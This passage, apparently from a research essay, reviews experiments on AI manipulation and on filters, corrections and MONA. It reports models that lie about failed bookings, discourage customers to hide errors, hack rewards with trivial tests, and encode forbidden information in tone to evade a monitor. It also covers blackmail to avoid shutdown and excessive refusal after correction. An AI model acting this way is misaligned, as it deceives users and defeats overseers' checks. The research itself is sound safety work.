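The model could use almost any reliable clue, but it made many mistakes when the clues were weak. Half the users in these tests were exploitable, so the results don't show that a model could pick out a 2% minority from subtle hints.

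Standard tests did not detect the targeting, and the model that targeted vulnerable people scored as slightly safer than the model before this training. One benchmark measures sycophancy by how far a model's accuracy changes when the user states an opinion about the answer, with higher scores indicating more sycophancy. The model scored 0.14 before training, 0.21 after training with only exploitable users, and 0.13 after training with 2% exploitable users. On a test for toxic language, the same three models scored 0.12, 0.18 and 0.10.

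### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples from two public datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they reduced harm only slightly in some settings. In the therapy setting, the examples lowered the sycophancy score to 0.06 and the toxicity score to 0.04, but the harmful behavior remained. This is probably because the safety examples resembled the benchmark questions more than they resembled the therapy conversations, so the model learned to behave well only on the benchmarks.

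Filtering worked better. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and could veto it before it entered the training data. The researchers compared four setups:

- A general prompt asked whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, problematic and inappropriate.
- A much longer prompt gave the filter a written set of principles, including honesty and respect for the user.
- A prompt asked for a harm rating from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation that scored above 2.
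- The general prompt returned, but the researchers trained the model on vetoed conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them.

Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, which counts in favor of patches. But none of the four setups was best throughout, and combining the 5-point rating with training on bad examples didn't add their advantages together. The researchers were surprised that filtering didn't help more, so they investigated and found two reasons.

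In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. Among the milder conversations that remained, slightly more encouraging replies earned slightly higher ratings. The model generalized from these small differences to extreme encouragement that it had never received a reward for. As training continued, the filter discarded a growing share of the therapy conversations, and eventually almost all of them.

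The model kept the blocked behavior instead of replacing it, so Yudkowsky's argument doesn't describe this failure. Three of the four setups discarded harmful conversations, which withholds a reward but adds no penalty. Rewarding mild encouragement also made extreme encouragement more common, contrary to the exponential-weighting model's simplifying assumption that training adjusts each kind of reply independently. The post concludes that removing every harmful example may not be enough if, among the harmless replies, slightly worse ones consistently earn higher ratings.

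In the other two settings, the filter missed the problem, most clearly with the booking assistant. Harmful advice on risky actions remained common in the conversations that passed the filter because the model encouraged people subtly.

### From false bookings to discouraged customers

As with the failed software installation, the user can't see the booking tool's error message and gives a low rating when told about it. When trained without a filter, the assistant learned three ways to avoid mentioning the error: claiming that the booking had succeeded, suggesting that the trip or event might not be a good idea, or carrying on as if it had never tried to book, for instance by asking for more details.

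In an example from Williams and colleagues, a user is considering a weekend pass to a film festival but worries that the subtitles might be tiring, and the booking tool returns an error. With the filter in place, the model learned to discourage the booking instead of claiming that it had succeeded, as it had learned to do without the filter.

- The original model mentions a slight technical issue and offers to try again.
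- The model trained without a filter claims to have found the information, and invents a pass for June 23 to 25 at a price of $50.
- The model trained with a filter agrees that subtitles can be tiring. It suggests watching a shorter film or a trailer before paying for a whole weekend, and never mentions the error.

Like the lie, the last reply avoids a lower rating by sparing the user the bad news, but it contains no false statement. Subtitles can be tiring, the user raised the subject, and a cautious friend might give the same advice. The reply is manipulative because the assistant gives this advice while hiding that it couldn't make the booking. The filter removed the net approval advantage of lying but not that of steering.

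The researchers had tried to make filtering easy. The filter's input included the failed tool call, and its prompt gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. GPT-4o-mini served as the filter and also measured the results, using a separate prompt that asked specifically whether the assistant was discouraging the booking. The model could detect the behavior with that specific prompt, even though it let the behavior through when prompted more broadly about harm.

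A developer who had noticed the discouragement could therefore have patched it too. The experiment included only one round of patching, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a second. The model might have found a third way to hide the error, such as asking for more details, or the honest report might have become the best remaining option. Yudkowsky's argument predicts a long sequence of such replacements in a rich domain, and the experiment confirms only one.

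Moreover, discouragement had already appeared alongside lying in training without the filter. This fits the probability models, in which blocking one channel leaves the others with a larger share, but it is less dramatic than an AI devising a new form of manipulation in response to a rule.

The setup may have favored this replacement. In at least some conversations, the error message ended with an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The assistant's general instructions also told it to handle errors gracefully and not to give ticket information that might be wrong. Talking the user out of the purchase complies with all of these instructions. With different instructions, the model might have learned a different replacement, or mentioned the error more often.

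It is debatable whether the filter leaves users better off. A false booking could leave someone at a hotel with no room, whereas someone the assistant discourages only misses a trip or a film. But the traveler will discover the lie and complain, as Williams and colleagues point out, and the discouraged customer may never suspect anything. The filter may have made each incident less harmful but much harder to find. Other research has found that training a model against a detector can either make the model honest or produce deception that the detector misses.

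### No planning required

Williams and colleagues explain that their method finds better-rated behavior by random sampling alone. The model produces varied replies, some of which happen to discourage the booking, and those replies pass the filter and earn good ratings. Training then makes similar replies more likely. The model didn't look for a gap in the filter, and it didn't need to know that the filter existed.

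This weakens the main reply to Yudkowsky as a defense of today's training methods, because training itself led the model to the gap. But the experiment is not evidence that models plan ways around penalties. The researchers expect methods that explore more widely to make manipulation more effective. A simpler method that trains only on the best conversations produced similar results, although the model learned more slowly and less reliably.

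The results are harder to interpret for Turner's version of the reply, in which an agent that values honesty rarely produces manipulative responses that training could select. Llama initially behaved well almost everywhere, but a few rounds of ratings overcame that good behavior. Perhaps the behavior was a shallow habit and deeper values would have lasted. The experiment can't distinguish a model with weak values from a model with none.

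Williams and colleagues also examined the trained models' reasoning by asking them to think in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Training changed this reasoning even though it had not used a scratchpad. The therapy model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers tested it on a user who asked about taking methamphetamine, with notes stating that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. Only one of 20 replies advised him not to take it. In rare cases, the model wrote openly about exploiting the user.

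The booking assistant's scratchpad is more relevant to Christiano's proposal that an overseer should approve each step of the reasoning. In one example, a user wants to fly to Bali but is worried about the monkeys, and the flight search fails. The assistant trained without a filter wrote that mentioning the error would not be helpful, which the overseer could catch and reject. The assistant trained with a filter wrote only that it would acknowledge the concern about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations. It didn't mention the error in its written reasoning or its reply. A reviewer who read only those reasoning steps would find little to object to, though this is a single example and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

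Some researchers expect manipulation to increase when an AI can influence a person now and collect the reward later. In exploratory experiments, Williams and colleagues trained models over as many as 10 conversation steps and found no significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training, so it is only weak evidence against the theory. But the therapy model learned its behavior from conversations with a single reply, so myopic training, which rewards only immediate results, would not have prevented it.

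### How realistic are the users and the filters?

The simulated users are the largest limitation. In the booking setting the tool always fails, and in the setting about risky actions, users who take the risk enjoy it. The researchers acknowledge that both are unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of real users who reward bad behavior would be enough to produce it, since the model can learn to target such users even when they make up 2% of the total. This answers the objection that most people are more sensible than the simulated users. But a language model prompted to play a user may reward the same behavior more consistently than people do, and consistent rewards are easier to learn from. The booking result depends less on this difference, because anyone who can't see the error is in the same position as the simulated user.

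The models were small, and the filter was a cheap general-purpose model from 2024. A large AI company could use a more capable filter, give it prompts about specific kinds of manipulation, and have people inspect what it approves. But the company would also be training a more capable assistant, and the experiment can't show whether the filter or the assistant would gain more.

Ratings from paid staff, the usual source of training data, would probably allow less targeting of individual raters. A model normally knows nothing about the staff member who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, which would still include hiding a failed booking.

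Williams and colleagues had no real users in their experiments and cited a study of people by Wen and colleagues as support. That study described behavior that resembles displacement. After training on ratings, its programming model wrote code that was partly wrong but passed every test the human evaluators had designed. The code was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people check for. If that finding were reliable, the evaluators' checks would have acted as penalties, and training would have moved the errors to places the evaluators didn't check.

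But because of the bugs described in the first section, the booking result has less human evidence behind it than it seemed to have in 2024. Wen and colleagues also argued that how well a method detects deliberately trained deception is a poor guide to whether it will detect unintended deception. This is plausible for the booking assistant, whose misleading replies look like ordinary advice, but the argument relies on the same experiments that had the bugs.

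*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports a newer experiment with nearly the same training loop. An assistant based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from conversations with a mixture of ordinary and biased users, and became substantially less honest when nearly 40% of the users were biased. This is compatible with the earlier result at 2%, because the newer experiment measured the model's general honesty, and a model that deceives only a small group can still score well overall. The experiment supports the claim that biased feedback can make a model dishonest, but it doesn't show whether a filter would change the form of the dishonesty.

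### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested an instruction to be truthful, which is a weaker safeguard than the training filter in the booking experiment. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each task, a model wrote two versions and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each version.

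Another model, GPT-4o, compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The table gives the share of messages in which GPT-4o found a problem, before and after training with the second method.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented products | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
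| Encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose despite the instruction to be truthful, which isn't surprising because the instruction had no effect on the score. The audience saw only the messages and couldn't check them, so an attractive false claim carried no penalty. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. In a news post, it raised the number of people killed in a bombing from 78 to 80.

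The changes look larger in relative terms. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, which is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases are less than two percentage points. The exception to these increases was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular with the audience while disinformation fell by more than a quarter. Selection for approval can favor accuracy when the audience happens to prefer accurate posts.

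Approval may not explain all of the increases. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches won only 0.08 percentage points more often than before, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Its social media posts show a similar pattern. If 1.7% of posts contain disinformation and the audience picks one of two, at most about 3.3% of the chosen posts can contain it, but after training on the chosen posts, the rate was 4.0%. Either the model generalized beyond the examples, as the therapy chatbot did, or fine-tuning made it less careful with facts in general. El and Zou mainly compare the trained model with the untrained one, which can't separate these explanations, but a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages could.

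They also showed product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Optimizing for a simulated audience can therefore produce text that real people like better. But misrepresentation in Llama's pitches had risen by only about 0.3 percentage points, so most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as better writing or exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to count.

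El and Zou penalized none of these behaviors, so their experiment can't show one replacing another. It does show that a low rate of misleading content can rise, usually modestly, when a model competes for approval. Some of that content may not be deception. The silicone claim in the watch example could be a sales tactic that training rewarded, or a hallucination unrelated to what sells. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the two when it traces where fabricated claims come from, and also studies persuasion that distorts or coerces without deceiving. A penalty on deceptive tactics may do little about hallucinated details, while a check against the product description would catch the silicone claim in either case.

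## Experiments on whether a correction spreads to cases it was not trained on

In the booking experiment, the filter removed false claims and the assistant learned to discourage customers instead. This shift would matter much less if training a model not to lie also made it less likely to steer, flatter or leave out information. In the probability model, if even a tenth of the penalty on lying carried over to steering, steering would grow to about 2% of replies instead of 13%.

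The most direct test would be to penalize a model for lying, omission and flattery during training, and measure steering before and after. Researchers would also need to train a second copy of the model on the same ratings without the penalties, because training on approval can change steering by itself. They would then have to measure the ratio of steering to honest replies. Steering's share of all replies would rise as lies and omissions disappeared, even if that ratio stayed the same.

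Most experiments hold out new situations instead of new channels, which makes the test easier to pass.

### Ten failures in small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that would fix ten failures in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four of these failures are close to manipulation. The agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five tests of each failure, without seeing the test questions. Chen and colleagues then measured the result on another test they had kept from the agents.

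| Failure | What the agents tried to improve | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Accuracy when users state an opinion, honest feedback, and not siding with users who were at fault | Correcting a false premise while the user pushes back |
| Deception | Honesty under pressure, including requests for disinformation | Honesty under a different incentive to deceive |
| Concealing uncertainty | Realistic confidence, and declining to answer when unsure | Uncertainty about science questions |
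| Reward hacking | Not exploiting a known scoring rule or tampering with a rubric | Choosing ethics over points in text adventures |

The rubric-tampering test comes from an earlier study of reward hacking, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024).

For all ten failures, the method that scored best on the agents' tests also beat the untrained model on the held-out test, so these corrections spread to new subjects and formats. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But each held-out test measured only the failure the agents had been trying to fix. A correction for deception, for example, was tested with a new reason to deceive but not with an opportunity to flatter.

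The gains also looked smaller in a more open-ended test. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and a judge rates the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to the best possible score. The two scales aren't equivalent, but much of the improvement may have been specific to the agents' tests. A method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, so ranking higher brought no measurable benefit in Petri.

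Corrections spread far less when the agents had only one test to improve. One team worked on a single test of prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt injection tests, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Three larger teams that each worked on a single jailbreak test also found almost no average improvement on the tests they hadn't used. A patch for one observed behavior is more like these single-test corrections than like those in the main experiment.

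Even several tests together didn't guarantee uniform improvement, and two forms of sycophancy can respond very differently to the same correction. Ordinary fine-tuning closed 37% to 41% of the gap on honest feedback but less than 2% of the gap on siding with users who were at fault. With more elaborate training methods allowed, the agents closed 68% of the first gap and 33% of the second.

### Correcting everything at once

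Chen and colleagues also ran the search on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, scoring ten kinds of harm at once, including deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. All ten improved in 116 of 340 trained versions of the smaller model and 141 of 227 versions of the larger one. This counts against the idea that reducing one bad behavior must increase another. However, the search scored all ten, so the result doesn't show that an unscored behavior would have improved.

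Excessive refusal, which the score did not measure, often got worse. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model beat the eventual winner on nine of the ten harms, but it refused harmless requests more often, so it failed a check that the researchers had added in advance. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without that check, the search would have selected a less helpful model and recorded it as the safest. This shortcut was much easier to anticipate than every way an assistant might mislead someone.

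### Refusing to misbehave, and explaining why

Ordinary safety training can be a narrow correction. In Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025), safety training worked on prompts like those it used, but misalignment persisted when the model acted as an agent. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar explanation for why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools.

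Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional training and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Blackmail is coercion more than manipulation, but the research is relevant because it compares narrow and broad corrections for the same failure.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
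| Refusing to misbehave in near-copies of the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenario, with replies that reason about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of those replies | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of an AI resisting almost the same temptation had little effect until the replies also gave reasons. Training on conversations in which the AI gave advice worked as well as the largest set of near-copies, even though the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools. The quality of the advice also mattered. The researchers had a model rewrite each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. When they skipped this step, the rate of misbehavior was 19%.

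The model trained on advice had the best overall score on a broader automated audit, whereas training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment on held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes what remains harder to detect.

Anthropic's own models illustrate the risk that a correction won't spread beyond cases like those it was trained on. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the research, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has committed blackmail in this evaluation, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both almost never committed blackmail in it, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike Sonnet 4.5's training.

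Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior, so it didn't test whether good values survive when ratings favor manipulation. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in an environment that encourages doing so.

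### Learning a principle from examples

Documents can help because examples alone often fit several principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two copies of a Llama model. One copy first trained on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first went on to prefer affordable art and transportation, and the second supported more pro-American political positions.

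Documents could help a model choose "report honestly" over "say whatever the rater will approve of" by raising the prior odds of the intended rule. They could also make Armstrong's proposal more practical, because the developers would explain the rule behind their patches instead of leaving the AI to guess it.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models trained on simple conversations would behave well as company email agents facing replacement. They measured the average rate of harmful action.

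| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on the documents alone or the conversations alone fell far short of training on both. But on Qwen3-32B, training on written reasoning caught up when it used far more conversations, so documents may help partly because they require less data.

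The held-out test covered the same subject as the training documents in a different format. The documents explained why an AI shouldn't let fear of termination distort its judgment, and in the test the AI faced the threat of replacement. A comparable experiment on manipulation would use training documents that explain honesty in general, then check for kinds of steering the documents never mentioned.

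Li and colleagues found some evidence against the claim that learned agents don't look for gaps in their constraints. When they taught models five rules without explaining them, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted the rules to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases, and Qwen3 did so in 6%. Adding more detailed rules reduced those rates to 12% and 2%, while explaining the values behind the original rules reduced them to 2% and zero.

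Direct training in honesty has produced smaller improvements. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested agents whose incentives conflicted with honesty, for instance when a customer was owed a refund. In one model, honesty training lowered the rate of deception in held-out situations from 21% to 17% or 18%. For one of the training methods, the uncertainty ranged from a 20-point decrease to a 12-point increase, so it may have had no effect. The study also found that training on dialogues graded for deception could make lies more likely to succeed without clearly making them more frequent, a change that would not show up in the rate of deception remaining after training.

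### Corrections with side effects

A correction can also make an untargeted behavior worse. Reward models often favor long replies, so Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a length penalty. They compared two penalty strengths with no penalty, using four training runs for each of the three conditions.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
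|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

After training with the penalty, the model became more confident while getting more answers wrong, which could easily mislead an overseer. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have considered the patch a success. The model's tendency to change its answers under pressure from users didn't change significantly either, so the side effect didn't extend to every bad behavior.

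Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimization pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler process may explain part of it. At the strongest setting, the penalty takes 8 points for every 100 tokens, so the model would lose roughly 1.6 points or more for 20 words of caution. Dropping the caution is an obvious way to avoid that loss. The overseer would still be worse informed, but Yudkowsky's argument requires the model to find another way to achieve what length had achieved, and in this case it wouldn't have.

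Methods that don't target any particular behavior can have uneven effects too. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied training that makes a model agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt, often by training it on its own answers. They applied seven such methods to 108 models they had deliberately given one of four faults. The two most effective methods against reward hacking reduced it in 80% of runs. But all seven methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it, and none reduced it in more than 42% of runs.

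The results suggest that the effect depends on how stable the fault is. Making a model consistent tends to remove misbehavior that appears only under some wordings, but it can strengthen a reliable habit of confirming a user's wrong answer. A stable form of flattery would then be harder to remove than an occasional lie. Each model was given only one fault, so the experiment can't establish whether reducing one fault increases another in the same model.

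### Models that recognize the test

A correction can also appear to spread because the model recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behavior, published a study of training models not to take covert actions, meaning actions they hide from their overseers. The training reduced covert actions in tests. But further experiments in the study found that reasoning about being tested also reduced them, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains. Some of the measured improvement may reflect awareness of the test.

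Suppose a model recognizes a share $a$ of its tests. If it misbehaves at rate $t$ when it recognizes a test and at rate $u$ when it doesn't, the measured rate is

$$m = at + (1-a)u$$

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it thinks it is being tested, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. If training raises the share of tests it recognizes from 20% to 80%, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 8% to 2%, even though the model would still misbehave 10% of the time in any situation it doesn't take for a test. Researchers can address this by comparing tests in which they encourage the model's suspicion that it is being tested with tests in which they suppress it, or by using situations the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

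Counting how often a model mentions being tested isn't enough to tell whether knowledge of evaluations affects its behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which documents about the design of evaluations made models score better on safety tests, although the models never mentioned being tested. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that visibly increased awareness, but that check could miss this effect. The effect also makes the results of training on documents harder to interpret, although documents that explain good values differ from documents that describe evaluations.

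### Testing a channel that nobody chose

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of replies can't establish whether a patch removed a bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true value of every reply. Their proof changes only the starting model and keeps the grader, the patch and the test set the same. The test scores are identical, but after training the patch removes the bias for one starting model and moves it elsewhere for another.

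The exponential formula shows why. Training on the same grader can make steering common in a model that occasionally steered before training, yet leave it at zero in a model that never did. The grader's scores for any fixed list of replies can't predict this difference, because they don't measure how often each model writes those replies.

Evaluators therefore have to examine what the trained model writes and measure other kinds of bad behavior besides the one they patched. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is sufficient if evaluators measure every relevant behavior. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed on methods for reducing bias in preference training reported all the evidence needed. Chen and colleagues tested the trained models' own replies, but in their main experiment they tested each correction only on the failure it was meant to fix.

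Researchers can hold out only channels they have thought of, and overseers may not recognize the one that matters. The UK AI Security Institute argues that when AI agents do alignment research, optimization concentrates their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Chen and colleagues' search, which tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, carries the same risk.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used new scenarios to find failures that the original blackmail test didn't cover. Frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled, and coached whistleblowers. These failures may have existed before anyone corrected the blackmail, so they aren't evidence of displacement. To test for displacement, researchers would have to run the new scenarios on versions of the same model from before and after the correction.

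## Experiments that limit how far approval is optimized

Filters and corrections work only if somebody recognizes at least some of the manipulation. Developers can instead leave all channels open and weaken the search for ways to use them. Quantilizers do this by limiting how much more common any action may become. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), limits which consequences count in training. The overseer scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be later, and training never uses the actual later results to reward or penalize that step.

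### Manipulation in one step or several

A step is whatever an agent does before it receives a reward or a response from its environment, such as one reply in a conversation. Single-step manipulation earns approval immediately, as a flattering reply does. Multi-step manipulation needs at least two steps that are worth little separately. For example, an agent might choose weak tests for its own work and later report that it passed them all.

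In situation $s_i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a_i$ that maximizes its own reward plus all the rewards that follow:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

The discount $\gamma$ can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the whole sum with a forecast:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

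Suppose the assistant with the failed installation chooses which checks to run and then writes its report. The overseer gives 6 points to thorough checks and 5 to selective ones, which look slightly odd. The report then earns 4 points if it has to list failures and 9 if every check passed. Under ordinary training without discounting, thorough checks total $6+4=10$ and selective checks total $5+9=14$, so the selective checks are reinforced. Under MONA, the choice of checks earns only its own 6 or 5 points, so the thorough checks are reinforced, even though the overseer never worked out what the selective ones were for. The net approval advantage of selective checks falls from 4 to −1, so in the exponential model more pressure makes them rarer.

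Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for instance by making a human rater expect good results.

### Three test environments

In the programming environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a problem. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program and received a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer, because otherwise it would have had little to learn.

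After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model was exploiting this arrangement. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. When trained with MONA on the same rewards, the model received a lower measured reward but did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

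The trivial tests were correct, so a strict grader would have given them full marks. The podcast host Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA hadn't learned to write them. Lindner thought the grading model probably favored more comprehensive tests even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. He considered this a fair imitation of a person who finds ten identical tests strange. MONA's success here seems to have depended on the overseer slightly preferring the honest step. If the overseer had been indifferent, training would not have pushed the trivial tests to become either rarer or more common.

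In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalized any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

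With ordinary training, the model's score was nearly perfect, and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its score dropped sharply. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

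The monitor didn't stop the model from concealing the information in the tone of the summary, but it probably didn't cause the concealment either, even though this looks like displacement by the penalty on mentioning nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

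The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, and the designers want it to push only one. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score with both. For the approval signal, the researchers calculated how well a player that behaved as intended would do from each position.

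*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from data that the original researchers released. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games and played as intended in 7.7%. After MONA, it blocked the camera and scored twice in none and played as intended in 99.9%. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the habit. At least in this game, then, MONA can remove multi-step misbehavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

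### The performance given up

In these environments, MONA mostly sacrificed reward that the designers didn't want the agent to earn. The loan model gave up the points it could get only by using nationality, and the programming model gave up points for passing worthless tests. Where the reward is accurate, a MONA agent would perform worse because, like Arthur at chess, it would miss brilliant moves that its overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues think it would be difficult or impossible for such an agent to learn the move that baffled top players when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made it in 2016.

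A MONA agent can still surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action is the score an expert would be expected to reach by taking over afterward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that optimizes this approval perfectly does at least as well as the expert, because it can choose a better action at every step. Lindner had a more practical reason for optimism. He often recognizes an excellent research proposal that he wouldn't have thought of himself. Filan suggested measuring the gain by training a Go program on a good amateur's judgments and seeing how much stronger than the amateur it became.

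### The case against patching

Farquhar and colleagues agree with much of Yudkowsky's complaint about patches. A patch works only if the overseer can tell that something went wrong, which becomes less likely as agents learn strategies that people don't understand. The designers must also fix the fault without ruining the agent and replace the old version before serious harm occurs.

Training against a monitor can make matters worse by teaching the agent to evade it. In the MONA paper's example, an agent trained to make money learns to send malicious code by email, and the developers penalize it whenever a scanner detects the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning may then teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks compression is useful for the task. This protection only works if the agent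 compresses and sends the code in separate steps. If it did both in one step, it would avoid the penalty within that step, and MONA would reinforce the evasion too.

In the programming environment, some models wrote programs that checked for each expected test and returned the matching answer without solving the problem. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step, so the researchers discouraged it with a patch that penalized long programs. Under ordinary training, the penalty probably strengthened the multi-step exploit, because a trivial test allows a shorter program. The researchers didn't report a comparison without the penalty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

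Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where developers can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. An approximately non-manipulative AI could easily be such a case.

### Can one step mislead the overseer?

The main objection is that a MONA agent can still choose a step because it misleads the person judging it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept this in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, but argue that a single action is easier to judge than a long plan because it gives the agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation. A long plan can also lead into situations that no human has experienced, where people have little basis for judgment. Designers also choose the size of a step, so they can keep its possible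 harm small.

In the comments on the post, one reader asked whether an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that looked good to its judges but accomplished nothing. Rohin Shah answered that an agent of modest ability would be inefficient but not useless. An inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on a restaurant's menu when the task is to book a table, but would then approve of going back, and wouldn't immediately make the same mistake again. Another participant argued that a person's approval is easier to manipulate when they judge the result of a task lasting weeks than when they judge one step.

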